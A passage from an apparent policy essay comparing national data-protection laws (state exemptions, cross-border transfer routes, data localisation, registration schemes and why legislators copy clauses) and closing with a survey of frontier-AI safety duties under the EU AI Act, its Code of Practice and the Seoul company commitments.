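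Malaysia has since passed a separate Data Sharing Act for data that public agencies exchange. A contractor who mishandles shared data faces a fine of up to 1 million ringgit or five years in prison, according to the law firm DFDL's *Malaysia*. The government is also planning a national data commission to enforce rules on personal data and AI, as reported in The Star's *Govt examining two acts to establish national data commission, says Gobind* (2026). The commission could close much of the gap, but only if its powers extend to ministries.

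Singapore's exemption is nearly as wide. Under section 4 of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, the main duties "do not impose any obligation on" a public agency. The Act defines public agencies to include every ministry, department and organ of state. A minister can add statutory bodies by publishing a notice, so the exemption can grow without a vote in parliament.

Public agencies are still exempt, but contractors that handle government data have lost their blanket exemption. ProteusCyber's copy of the older text also exempts any organisation "acting on behalf of a public agency", and the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Bill* (2020) removed those words.

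Singapore's agencies follow Smart Nation Singapore's *Government Personal Data Protection Policies* (2020), which restrict what they may collect and disclose but let one agency pass data to another when a ministerial direction requires it. These policies are better than no rules, but the government writes them itself, and an agency that breaks them does not answer to the data-protection regulator.

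Abu Bakar Munir, a Malaysian law professor, warned in the Daily Express article *Why shouldn't PDPA apply to government, asks expert* (2023) that Malaysia's exemption for government could deter foreign investors. He also said that only Malaysia and Singapore had such an exemption. In 2025 Brunei passed a law closely modelled on Singapore's, so it may now have one too.

Thailand has a narrower exemption. Its *Personal Data Protection Act* (2019) covers the public sector in general, so a state hospital has much the same duties as a private one. Section 4 exempts "operations of public authorities having the duties to maintain state security" and defines security broadly enough to include public safety, money laundering, forensic science and cybersecurity. It also exempts parliament, the courts and credit bureaus. Most exempt bodies must still meet the Act's security standard for the data they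 hold.

The Thai cabinet can exempt more organisations by royal decree, for any purpose in the public interest. Although this power was meant for special cases, the cabinet used it to postpone the Act twice, through the *Royal Decree Determining departments and businesses* and a 2021 amendment. Together they suspended most of the law for two years.

### What Convention 108+ would allow

The Council of Europe's Convention 108+ would not permit a blanket exemption like Malaysia's, because the treaty covers the public sector and allows only limited exceptions. Under the Council's *Guidelines on the general principles of Article 11 of the Modernised Convention* (2025), a state must tie each exception to specific data processing, so it cannot exempt a whole sector, even defence or law enforcement.

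Several of the treaty's duties have no exceptions. Even an intelligence service must have a legal basis for using personal data, use it proportionately, keep it secure and add safeguards for sensitive data. Thailand's law holds its exempt agencies only to the security duty, so it falls well short of the treaty too. Singapore comes closer than its Act alone suggests, because some administrative rules count as "law" under the guidelines, but its agencies would still need an independent supervisor.

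However, the treaty is not especially strict. It attaches more conditions to exceptions than the 1981 text did, but it also allows them for "other essential objectives of general public interest", which could cover a great deal. Wetzling and Dietrich told the Council of Europe in *Report on the need for a Guidance note on Art 11* that many of the exceptions were too broad. The guidelines that followed only interpret the treaty and create no new obligations.

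Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have not joined Convention 108+, so they are not violating it. All three comply with ASEAN's 2016 framework, which lets states exempt any sector. Malaysia and Singapore had passed their Acts years earlier, so ASEAN was probably accommodating exemptions that already existed. The three countries' laws are no weaker than the ASEAN framework, but every duty in the Malaysian Act is narrower in scope than its counterpart in Convention 108+, even where the wording is identical.

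### Reach over foreign companies

Malaysia's Act applies to a company based abroad only if it uses equipment in Malaysia to process data for more than passing it through the country. Such a company must name a representative in Malaysia. The Act also excludes data processed outside the country unless someone intends to process it further in Malaysia.

These rules closely follow the EU's 1995 directive, written when handling a country's data usually meant having a computer there. A foreign app that keeps Malaysian users' data on servers in another country could argue that it has no equipment in Malaysia. (European regulators once answered this argument by treating a user's own computer as equipment, which was ingenious but never very comfortable.)

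The GDPR replaced the equipment test with one that covers a foreign company if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Section 5 of the Thai Act has almost the same two conditions and, like the GDPR, applies even if the goods or services are free. Thailand also requires foreign companies covered by this rule to appoint a local representative, with some exceptions.

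So each country's rule for covering foreign firms is the one Europe was using when that country drafted its law. Later EU changes do not carry over automatically. Malaysia's Act still contained the equipment test in July 2023, five years after the EU had abandoned it.

On paper, Singapore's Act has the widest reach of the three. It uses neither test, defines an "organisation" to include bodies with no office or legal existence in Singapore, and has no general requirement for a local representative.

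Enforcing such a claim is harder. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, €30.5 million. The company called the decision unenforceable. Côte d'Ivoire's order against Yango had more force, because the ride-hailing app had drivers and customers in the country. Doing business in the country seems to matter more than the wording of the clause. A local representative is therefore useful, because a regulator can at least serve papers on one.

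Meta was fined in 2023 for breaking the rules on sending data to the United States. The fine did not depend on the law's reach over foreign companies, because Meta has a subsidiary in Ireland. Transfer rules let a regulator influence what happens abroad by acting against a company at home.

### Four routes out of the country

Most data-protection laws let a company send personal data abroad by one of several routes:

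- An approved-country list. The government or regulator decides that another country protects data well enough, and companies may then send data there freely. The EU's adequacy decisions work this way.
- A contract. The recipient promises the sender that it will protect the data, often in standard wording. Corporate groups can use binding internal rules instead.
- Certification. The company relies on a certificate from a recognised scheme such as CBPR.
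- Consent. The person agrees to the transfer after learning about the risks.

Many laws also allow transfers that are necessary for certain purposes, such as booking a hotel abroad or saving a life. Consent is usually the weakest protection, because it permits the transfer without requiring anything of the recipient.

Regional templates enter national law through the contract and certification routes. Singapore already accepted APEC's CBPR certificates, and in March 2026 it amended its regulations to accept Global CBPR certificates too (Paulger, 2026, *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region*, Future of Privacy Forum). The Global CBPR Forum's *SG Global CBPR Enforcement Mapping* matches the scheme's criteria to sections of Singapore's Act. For example, the criterion on telling people why a company collects their data corresponds to section 20. Because of this overlap, the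 regulator can enforce a company's voluntary commitment under the scheme as a statutory duty.

Thailand did something similar for contracts. In 2023, Paulger's earlier brief, *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the Asia-Pacific Region (APAC)*, found it unclear whether companies in Indonesia, Thailand or Vietnam could rely on ASEAN's model clauses. That December, Thailand's regulator issued two notifications, in force from March 2024, that accept both the ASEAN clauses and the EU's standard contract. A company that writes its own contract must cover security, deletion, individual rights and breach notification within 72 hours.

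Suppose a Thai retailer hires a Malaysian firm to process customer records. Thailand has not approved any country to receive personal data, so the retailer cannot rely on a list of approved countries. It can instead sign ASEAN's contract for processors, and Thai law then treats the transfer as properly protected. The Malaysian firm takes on enforceable duties, even though ASEAN calls the contract voluntary. But neither the contract nor Malaysia's data-protection Act binds the Malaysian government.

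The table draws mainly on Paulger's two briefs.

| Country | Approved-country list | Contract | Certification | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | None | Accepted, including ASEAN's | APEC and Global CBPR | Accepted |
| Thailand | In the law, but empty | Accepted, including ASEAN's and the EU's | Accepted | Accepted |
| Malaysia | Abolished; companies judge the destination | Accepted, including ASEAN's and the EU's | Accepted, including APEC CBPR | Accepted |
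| Australia | In the law, but empty | Possible; no official text | In the law, but no scheme approved | Accepted |
| India (from May 2027) | Not needed; government may bar countries | Optional | Optional | Not a separate route |
| Vietnam | None | Not a route | Not a route | Not a route; companies must file an assessment |

The approved-country list is an example of a clause that countries adopt but barely use. Malaysia had one for more than a decade and never put a country on it. Thailand's and Australia's were still empty in July 2026. Judging another country's law is slow and diplomatically awkward, whereas accepting an existing contract takes one line in a regulation.

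Brunei copied even more closely. Section 24 of its 2025 law is nearly identical to Singapore's transfer clause, which requires companies to meet requirements set out in regulations. Singapore's regulations give companies several ways to transfer data abroad. Brunei had not issued any regulations by July 2026, so the only option the clause left companies there was to ask the regulator for an exemption.

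Malaysia replaced its unused list with a test that companies apply themselves. Since April 2025 a company may send data to a country whose law is "substantially similar" to Malaysia's, or where the data will have equivalent protection. It must first write an assessment, valid for three years, covering matters such as individual rights, breach notification and whether the foreign regulator can enforce the law. The company does not have to file this assessment, and it has an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion.

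Convention 108+ gives a larger role to the regulator, which must be able to demand proof that a company's safeguards work and to suspend or prohibit the transfer. Transfers between parties are easier, because a state generally may not block them or require special permission merely to protect personal data. It can still do so if there is a serious risk that someone is using the transfer to evade the treaty, or if it belongs to a regional bloc with harmonised rules, as EU members do.

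### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Paulger identifies six trends in Asia and the Pacific. Governments are relying more on contracts, internal rules and certification. More of them provide for approved-country lists, while India permits transfers by default and reserves the power to bar destinations. Some are introducing new restrictions on sensitive or strategic data. Several now expect companies to assess the risks of a transfer. Regional schemes are becoming more widely used, and penalties are rising.

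The evidence is strong for the first trend, since regulators in Thailand and Malaysia have issued usable rules, but weaker for some of the others. The new lists are mostly empty. Paulger counts Sri Lanka among the countries that require risk assessments, but its requirement comes from a draft directive under provisions that the government has suspended.

Paulger also describes a shift to "hard enforcement", but the examples given are maximum penalties, not enforcement cases. Vietnam can fine a company up to 5% of its previous year's revenue for breaking the transfer rules, and Brunei can fine a large organisation up to 10% of its local turnover.

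Paulger lists every Indonesian route for cross-border data transfers as unclear because the implementing rules were unfinished. Indonesia has since issued those rules, but some of them cannot work until it sets up its data-protection authority.

### Rules that keep data at home

Data localisation rules require organisations to store data, or at least a copy of it, inside the country. The regional templates do not require localisation, and some trade agreements restrict it. Where it appears in national law, legislators or regulators have added it.

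Indonesia has relaxed its data-localisation rule. A 2012 regulation required operators of electronic systems for public services to put their data centres in the country, but the government never fully clarified which private companies this covered. Under Regulation 71 of 2019, public bodies must keep their systems and data in Indonesia unless the necessary storage technology is unavailable there. Private companies may generally store data abroad if Indonesian ministries and law-enforcement agencies can still supervise them and get access. Banks and other financial firms follow their own regulators' rules.

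The Indonesian government gave up control over where most companies keep their data but insisted on access to it, which was apparently its main purpose from the start.

Vietnam's Cybersecurity Law of 2018 required companies providing online services in Vietnam to store users' data there, and foreign ones to open a local office. A 2022 decree limited these requirements for foreign companies. They applied only to certain kinds of service, and only after someone had used the service to break the cybersecurity law and the company had failed to comply with the Ministry of Public Security's requests. Domestic companies had to store the data locally in any case.

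Vietnam's Data Law, in force since July 2025, covers all digital data, including non-personal data. It creates two restricted categories, and the prime minister decides what they include. A company must notify the authorities five days before exporting "important" data, such as data that could affect defence, the economy or public health. Exporting "core" data, which affects those interests directly, requires government approval after a ten-day review.

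The personal-data law that followed in 2026 keeps the duty to file an assessment of each transfer with the same ministry. It exempts state agencies, people who send their own data abroad, and companies that store employees' data in the cloud. Where both laws apply to the same data, a company must comply with both, but under a decree it does not have to assess the risks twice.

Bangladesh and India have narrower localisation rules. Under Bangladesh's 2025 ordinance, organisations may use foreign cloud services but must keep a "synchronized real-time copy" in the country. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store transaction data only in India, though they may process it abroad if they delete the foreign copy within a day. India's 2025 rules also let the government designate other personal data that the largest organisations may not export.

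### Registration schemes

African laws commonly require organisations to register with the data protection authority or notify it of their data processing. The ECOWAS act includes the same requirement, so West African laws that impose it are not adding to their regional model. Kenya's registration duty goes beyond Convention 108+, which contains no such duty.

The EU's 1995 directive also had a general duty of this kind. The GDPR abolished it on the grounds that it created a lot of paperwork without always improving protection. Malaysia's 2010 Act, which also predates the GDPR, has a registration scheme for certain classes of organisation.

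A register can be useful to the public if it shows who holds personal data and why. It also helps a new regulator find the organisations it is supposed to supervise, and registration fees can pay for inspections. But a regulator that can withdraw a registration has considerable power over the organisation, which is more worrying when the regulator takes instructions from a minister.

### Whom do the additions serve?

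Local storage can help individuals. A domestic court can order files deleted from a local server more easily than from one overseas, and foreign governments may find the data harder to obtain. But storing data locally does not make it secure. Bangladesh's rule creates a second copy that could be stolen, since the first can stay abroad.

The details suggest that these rules mostly serve state control. Vietnam's Data Law sorts data by its importance to the nation, and a ministry may suspend transfers that threaten defence or security. Bangladesh's authority can make an organisation leave a cloud provider within 60 days if the provider's location threatens the national interest, though it can also do so after a data breach. Indonesia's rule for private companies guarantees access for officials. None of these provisions gives the people described in the data a new right to see it, correct it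 or object to its use.

Localisation and state exemptions are also worse together than either is alone. In December 2026 two Malaysian MPs, one from each side of parliament, called for stronger data sovereignty because they were worried about AI and where data is stored (Chung, 2026, *MPs call for stronger data sovereignty amid security concerns*). Keeping Malaysians' data in Malaysia might well protect it from foreign agencies, but it would also put more of the data within reach of a government that the country's data-protection Act does not cover.

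## Why legislators keep a clause

Drafters may keep a clause because a neighbour's statute has it, the EU wants it before allowing data transfers, a treaty requires it, or people at home are asking for it. Several of these reasons usually apply to the same law, but each favours different clauses, so a single clause is easier to explain than a whole law.

| Explanation | Clauses it expects to last | Evidence that would support it |
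|---|---|---|
| Copying, through shared language and drafting aid | Whatever the source text contains, useful or not | Identical wording, including mistakes and outdated rules |
| Market access | Those the EU examines before it allows free data flows | Changes during or just before talks with the EU |
| Treaty accession | Those in the treaty | Changes between invitation and joining |
| Learning and domestic demand | Those that answer a local problem | Changes after a scandal; departures from the template |

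### One sentence in eight laws

Cottier and Greenleaf find almost the same rule on linking databases, such as a tax register and a health register, in the laws of eight African countries: Senegal, Mauritania, Benin, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Congo-Brazzaville, Gabon and Algeria. The rule, which they quote in French, allows organisations to link files only if this causes no discrimination and does not reduce people's rights, freedoms and safeguards.

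Copying is the obvious explanation. All eight countries publish their laws in French, though they are spread across West, Central and North Africa and so don't share a regional template. EU pressure is a poor explanation, because Cottier and Greenleaf list special rules on linking files among the few features found only in African laws.

The exact route is less clear. The rule is in article 54 of Senegal's 2008 Act, the *Loi sur la protection des données à caractère personnel*, not article 28 as Cottier and Greenleaf say, and its wording is different. Later drafters may have shortened Senegal's version or copied from one another.

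Cottier and Greenleaf also trace a longer chain of influence, from French law and the EU's 1995 directive to Senegal's Act, then to the ECOWAS act, and then to the African Union's Malabo Convention. A 2011 draft of that convention, the *Projet de convention de l'Union africaine*, shows that Senegal's text reached the continental level. Its list of data uses that need the regulator's permission is nearly identical to Senegal's. Senegal's government had introduced its bill as a way to "combler ce vide juridique" (fill this legal void), and the draft convention's preamble repeats the phrase about the whole continent.

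The draft drops much of Senegal's detail, though:

- Senegal's regulator can impose fines of 1 million to 100 million CFA francs, or roughly $1,600 to $163,000 by DataGuidance's conversion. The draft provides for a fine but gives no amount.
- Senegal's commissioners serve four-year terms, and the government cannot remove them during a term. The draft keeps the ban on giving them instructions but has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.
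- Senegal's regulator has two months to answer a request, extendable once, after which silence counts as approval. The draft leaves the deadline open and omits the rule on silence, which arguably makes it stricter.

No single fine would suit more than fifty economies, but protection from dismissal would have worked in all of them. The drafters omitted that protection but kept a requirement that the authority include senators and senior judges from the Council of State and the Court of Cassation, French-tradition institutions that many English-speaking African countries do not have.

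Influence may also have run the other way, from the African Union to ECOWAS. *GLOBAL RECs*, a report on Africa's regional economic communities, says African Union harmonisation efforts directly influenced the ECOWAS framework. The Union began drafting its convention in 2009, a year before ECOWAS adopted its act, so the drafters could have borrowed from each other.

Outside help also encouraged copying. French-speaking African countries modelled their regulators on France's CNIL, and an association of French-speaking regulators shares advice among its members. EU experts worked on the ITU project that produced model laws for southern and central Africa.

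Many African laws kept prior declaration after the EU abandoned it, which is further evidence of copying. Legislators simply following the EU's current wishes would have little reason to keep it, although regulators may defend it for the fees and information it brings.

### What the European market rewards

Even Senegal's drafters had trade in mind. The memorandum that accompanied their bill names European requirements on data transfers as one of its bases.

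The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules through trade the "Brussels effect". According to *Trump's EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the 'Brussels Effect'* (University of Southampton), she argues that companies that want to sell in Europe adopt its standards for their business worldwide, and their home governments then pass similar laws. E-International Relations reports her view that the governments do this because these companies lobby them to put local competitors under the same rules.

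Adequacy decisions, which require protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, offer governments a more direct reward. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a report by ITIF, a think tank critical of EU technology rules, cites a study that found up to 14% more digital trade for countries with adequacy decisions.

Japan changed several clauses before it obtained adequacy in 2019. Zhang (2025), in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, counts three European elements in Japan's law in 2005, 12 more by 2016 and another two by 2022. The 2016 group includes special treatment for sensitive data, limits on transfers to countries without equivalent protection, and an independent authority. According to Zhang, Japan created the authority partly to meet the EU's adequacy criteria.

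According to Zhang's comparison, Japan did not require impact assessments or data protection officers even in 2022. The EU evidently did not insist on either. This may help explain why assessment duties are much rarer in national laws than independent authorities.

The EU's influence also had limits inside Japan. As a condition of adequacy, Japan adopted Supplementary Rules that give extra protection to data received from the EU. Japanese customers' data gets this protection only if it also came from the EU. A country that adopts a clause to gain market access can therefore protect foreigners better than its own residents.

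Zhang attributes most of Japan's changes to "socialisation", meaning that long contact with European officials and institutions made their standards familiar. Masao Horibe, who helped draft Japan's law and later chaired its authority, had been in the OECD group that wrote the 1980 privacy guidelines. Zhang's explanation is plausible, but it also counts the EU–Japan trade negotiations as socialisation, and a government that changes its law during trade talks may have adopted its partner's values or may only want the trade deal.

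Singapore is hard to explain with any simple trade theory. It is the EU's largest trading partner in ASEAN, yet Zhang finds that its law adopted few European elements over three decades and concludes that Singapore adopted those few mainly to compete for business.

In Africa, adoption of data-protection rules correlates with trade with Europe. Mailyn Fidler's chapter in Atuguba and colleagues ranks countries by their importance to the EU as trading partners. The median rank was about 77th for countries that had joined the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty, 94th for those with only a domestic law, 107th for those that had signed only the Malabo Convention, and 131st for those that had taken none of these steps.

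Fidler calls trade one of many possible variables. Bigger economies trade more with everyone and have more officials to write laws, and her rankings do not adjust for this. The rankings also measure only whether a country legislated at all, so they cannot explain why it kept one clause and dropped another.

### Laws that came before the treaty

In *The 'Strasbourg Effect' on data protection in light of the 'Brussels Effect'*, Bygrave (2021) names the possible influence of Convention 108+ on non-European states after Strasbourg, the seat of the Council of Europe. If joining the treaty shapes national law, we would expect candidates to add missing clauses between their invitation and their accession.

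Senegal, by contrast, passed its Act in 2008, before acceding to Convention 108 in 2016, according to DataGuidance. The memorandum lists the bill's bases as the UN's 1990 guidelines, the European transfer requirements and a Senegalese law on the information society, but not Convention 108. The treaty may have influenced the Act indirectly, through the European texts, but Senegal's accession came too late to explain the Act.

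The other seven non-European parties also legislated years before they joined, according to the dates in Boshe and Goberna Caride's *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*. Argentina and Uruguay had even received EU adequacy decisions, in 2003 and 2012, before they joined. Accession seems mostly to have confirmed choices these countries had already made. The treaty encourages this order by requiring states to have the necessary rules in place by the time they join.

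Mauritius replaced its data-protection law in 2017, soon after joining the Council of Europe treaty. But its data-protection office gave timely compliance with the GDPR as one of the reasons, so the change is better evidence of the EU's influence than of the treaty's. The two are hard to separate, since joining the treaty is one way for a country to show the EU that it takes data protection seriously.

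The Malabo Convention shows the same pattern. Fidler finds that 53% of its signatories already had a data-protection law when they signed, another 20% passed one afterwards, and 27% had none.

Convention 108+ could have a stronger effect once it is in force, because a government that wants to join would first go through an examination that gives it a list of defects to fix. The government could still drop the clauses later, as Mexico showed when it abolished its data-protection authority.

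### Learning and demand at home

When a government legislates after a scandal, foreign pressure is a poor explanation for the timing. Corning (2024), in *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia*, argues that growing digital economies created local demand for privacy law, and that governments learned from rising threats to data security. In Corning's view, the EU looks decisive if researchers study how drafters use the GDPR as a script, but domestic causes become clearer if they study how officials first came to see a problem.

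Both accounts can be true of the same law. A leak may persuade a government to legislate, and its lawyers may then consult the GDPR when drafting the law. The trade-policy think tank ECIPE reported that in October 2018 Malaysia announced a review of its law to crack down on data breaches, possibly following the GDPR's model. Parliament added a breach-notification duty in 2024. The duty addresses the original concern, though six years is slow for an emergency response.

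Latin America has the clearest examples of clauses that originated locally. Several countries created a constitutional right called *habeas data*, which lets people see and correct records about themselves. Guatemala had it in 1985 and Brazil in 1988, before the EU's first data-protection directive. Boshe and Goberna Caride trace it to military rule, when families needed information about relatives who had disappeared. Latin American rights of access and correction would probably have survived without a European template.

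Domestic law can also make a right stronger than the template's version. Boshe and Goberna Caride describe how the Dominican Republic's Constitutional Court objected to a GDPR-like law because it restricted people's rights over intelligence agencies' databases. The constitution guaranteed those rights without such a limit.

Fidler treats African governments as political actors with their own reasons for adopting European rules. In cybersecurity, where the EU had less to offer or withhold, weaker states backed the Malabo Convention to assert control over their own rules. In data protection, states with more trade at stake followed Europe. She expects they might choose differently if the balance of material benefits changed. On that view, a country that keeps a clause for the sake of trade may drop it if the trade benefit shrinks.

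Kenya's 2019 Act fits nearly every explanation. In a 2018 court case, a party argued that Kenyans risked breaching the GDPR without adequate rules of their own. The EU supported the bill, according to ITIF, and the drafters copied much of the GDPR's structure. But the list of harmful breaches in the later regulations came from Singapore. Kenya had no comparable market reason to imitate Singapore, so that choice looks more like learning.

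### What pushes clauses out

Bradford's theory predicts that exporters will lobby for European-style clauses. A company that sells nothing in Europe has reason to oppose them, because it would pay to comply without gaining a market. Lobbying by such companies would produce small-business exemptions like those in Vietnam's law. But a legislature worried about cost might write the same exemptions unprompted, so they alone don't prove that anyone lobbied.

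Duties that need staff cost the state the most. A right of access can stay in a statute for years at no cost to the state, but a regulator that reads impact assessments has to pay expert staff every year. Governments short of money therefore have a reason to choose clauses that work without an official's involvement, or to keep the expensive ones without funding them.

Security ministries are a more likely source of exemptions for the state. *From fragmentation to interoperability* compares data-protection rules in four ASEAN countries with the GDPR. It finds "selective transplantation" and gives Vietnam's "security-oriented stance" as an example. Vietnam put its Ministry of Public Security in charge of data protection, which fits that description.

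But security interests do not always get a full exemption. Senegal's 2008 Act covers files on defence and public security, subject to exceptions. A government commissioner attends every meeting of the regulator and explains the government's position, but cannot vote.

Trade agreements put pressure on one family of clauses, the cross-border rules. The CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries that the United Kingdom has since joined, took effect between its first six parties on 30 December 2018. Greenleaf (2019), in *Global Data Privacy Laws 2019*, notes that it limits both restrictions on data exports and rules that keep data at home. Under Article 14.11, each party must let covered businesses send data abroad, including personal data, for the conduct of their business. A party may restrict this only if the restriction passes three tests:

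1. It serves a legitimate public policy objective.
2. The state does not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or that disguises a restriction on trade.
3. It restricts transfers no more than the objective requires.

Suppose a member bans the export of private clinics' health records except to countries on an approved list. Privacy is a legitimate objective, so the ban passes the first test. It could fail the second if the government approves one trading partner and leaves out another whose law is just as good. It could fail the third if a standard contract would protect the records equally well. The government could probably keep the clause by also allowing exports under such a contract and by approving countries on published criteria.

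The agreement therefore favours flexible transfer rules over bans, and it also discourages local-storage requirements. It restricts a state's handling of its own files much less, because the chapter excludes government-held information. A separate exception covers essential security interests. Vietnam, a member, still requires companies to get official approval before exporting "core" data.

These rules can also conflict with European ones. Greenleaf warns that at least three of the first six parties may already have made contrary commitments. For example, a country that had promised the EU to restrict onward transfers might have to defend that restriction against a CPTPP partner.

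### Do copied rules suit poorer countries?

Critics of transplanted law argue that the GDPR was designed for European problems. Boshe and Goberna Caride point out that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains no right to privacy and gives the family and community a large role. People in such a setting may give little support to a law built around an individual's control of data, and may not use rights they did not ask for.

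ITIF objects that EU-style rules consume scarce money and skills, and that most poorer countries never receive an adequacy decision in return. In January 2026 it counted 16 adequacy decisions, of which only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, went to countries in the Global South. Kenya, India and South Africa had adopted similar rules and received nothing comparable.

That is a serious complaint, but some of ITIF's evidence for the costs is weak. It cites a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output, attributed to data restrictions between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR did not apply until May 2018, and most of South Africa's data-protection Act took effect in July 2020, so neither can have caused much of that fall. ITIF also blames the GDPR for rules that require data to be stored locally, which the GDPR does not impose. Boshe and Goberna Caride treat such rules in Rwanda, South Africa and Nigeria as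 departures from the European model.

The usual reply to the critics is that legislators select what suits them. Some have made real choices that did not come from the GDPR. Eswatini, for instance, followed the SADC model law in allowing class actions, in which many people bring a claim together, and some African laws let relatives inherit rights over a dead person's data.

Omissions are harder to interpret. Boshe and Goberna Caride report that Ghana left out integrity and confidentiality, and that Nigeria left out data minimisation, the rule against collecting more than necessary. But Cottier and Greenleaf list Ghana among the countries with a security duty and Nigeria among those that limit collection. Both accounts can be true if each law omits these items from its list of named principles but includes them elsewhere as duties. Boshe and Goberna Caride say they can't tell whether the omissions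 were deliberate.

One supposed adaptation may be a translation error. The Malabo Convention requires states to recognise "the rights of local communities" when they protect personal data, and Boshe and Goberna Caride read this as a concession to communal values. But the African Union's French draft uses "collectivités locales", the ordinary French term for local government. Senegal's Act used the same phrase six years before the convention, and it also lists "collectivités locales" with the state as public bodies that process data. The clause therefore probably protects the rights of local governments.

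This shows that some of the evidence for adaptation is evidence of copying. Greenleaf and Cottier likewise conclude that distinctively African elements do not characterise the continent's data privacy laws. The copying doesn't show that the laws suit their countries badly.

### Which explanation fits which clauses

| Clause family | Best explanation | What the evidence cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
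| Conduct and rights | Copying in French-speaking Africa; domestic demand in Latin America | Nearly every template has these clauses, so all the theories predict them |
| Assessing and reporting | Domestic demand for breach rules, with wording from abroad | The GDPR spread while data breaches were also becoming a bigger public concern |
| Authority and sanctions | Market access in Japan; copying of the French model in much of Africa | Whether trade talks or long contact with European officials mattered more |
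| Scope and exemptions | Domestic politics, especially state security | Whether a ministry demanded an exemption or drafters inherited it |
| Cross-border rules | Market access for transfer limits; state security for local storage | Whether drafters wanted EU data or simply copied the EU's transfer clause |

Treaty accession is not the best explanation for why legislators kept any family of clauses. This may be partly because the 1981 treaty had weak checks, so this finding is a poor guide to what Convention 108+ could do.

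The EU may soon provide a better test. It is simplifying its digital rules through its "digital omnibus" package, and ECDPM, a think tank on Europe's relations with Africa, reports criticism that this could roll back digital rights. Future of Privacy Forum expects African reforms to follow changes in the places that influenced the original laws. If the EU relaxes a duty and other countries soon do the same, their legislators were probably following the EU. If they keep the duty, either people in those countries value it or nobody has yet acted to remove it.

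West African legislators will face a sharper choice between following their regional template and protecting their trade with Europe. Africa Legal describes a revised ECOWAS act that accepts standard contracts for data transfers within the bloc and sets stricter safeguards for data leaving Africa. A country that followed the act by tightening its rules on transfers to Europe could harm that trade.

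## The frontier-AI safety clauses that other countries can copy

The EU's AI Act is the only regional text in force that places binding safety duties on the developers of frontier AI. Countries outside the EU can copy its clauses, or those of the voluntary Code of Practice that fills in the detail, but they have no duty to. The Council of Europe's AI treaty and ASEAN's two guides to AI governance contain no clauses written for frontier models. The other main source of clauses to copy is a set of promises that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more companies joined later.

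Article 55 of the EU AI Act places four duties on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's nearest term for a frontier model. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

These duties take up less than a page. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expanded them into a safety and security chapter with ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

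Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a provider may use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies some other way. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, though xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

### Which models the rules cover

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets a compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) for training. A common estimate for language models is:

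training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

A threshold on training computation lets a developer work out before training whether the rule will apply, and the regulator doesn't have to test anything. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Cheaper hardware also brings unremarkable models above it.

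The Act therefore treats the threshold as a presumption that a provider can contest. The European Commission can also change the number without a new Act, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

A regulator with the power to designate models can apply the rules to one that falls below the threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models already covered.

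The two clauses work best together. The assessment duty in India's data-protection Act relies on designation alone, so it applies to nobody until the government names someone. If a country copied only the EU's threshold, the rule would apply from the start, but parliament would have to amend it whenever the number went out of date.

Two further scope rules matter to middle powers, which mostly use models trained by foreign companies. The Act covers providers wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It also exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but the European Commission's *Article 53* withholds that exemption from models with systemic risk, so their developers can't avoid the rules by publishing the weights.

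However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff could argue that the Act does not yet apply to that model.

### Safety frameworks, risk assessment and mitigation

The Code requires signatories to write a safety framework, keep it up to date and apply it to each model. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote an outline based largely on the Code. The outline's headings include resources, risk culture, incident readiness, record keeping, and events that should prompt a review.

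Risk assessment means working out what harm a model could cause and how likely that harm is. Mitigation means reducing the risk, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who can use it. The Code connects the two in sequence:

1. The developer identifies systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
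2. It analyses each risk using model tests and other evidence.
3. It compares the results with levels of acceptable risk that it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error.
4. If a risk is too high, it adds mitigations and assesses the model again. It may not go ahead until the risk is acceptable.
5. It sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report covering the model, its risks and the mitigations. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the report is due before the model goes on the market.

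This is much more specific than the impact assessments in data-protection laws, but it shares their weakness of letting the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a lenient standard if it has staff who can recognise one.

The Seoul commitments follow similar logic without a regulator. Companies promised to define intolerable risks, publish a safety framework, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, and about a dozen of the 20 companies had published one by that spring. That is a fair result for a promise with no penalty, but it doesn't show that such promises are reliable.

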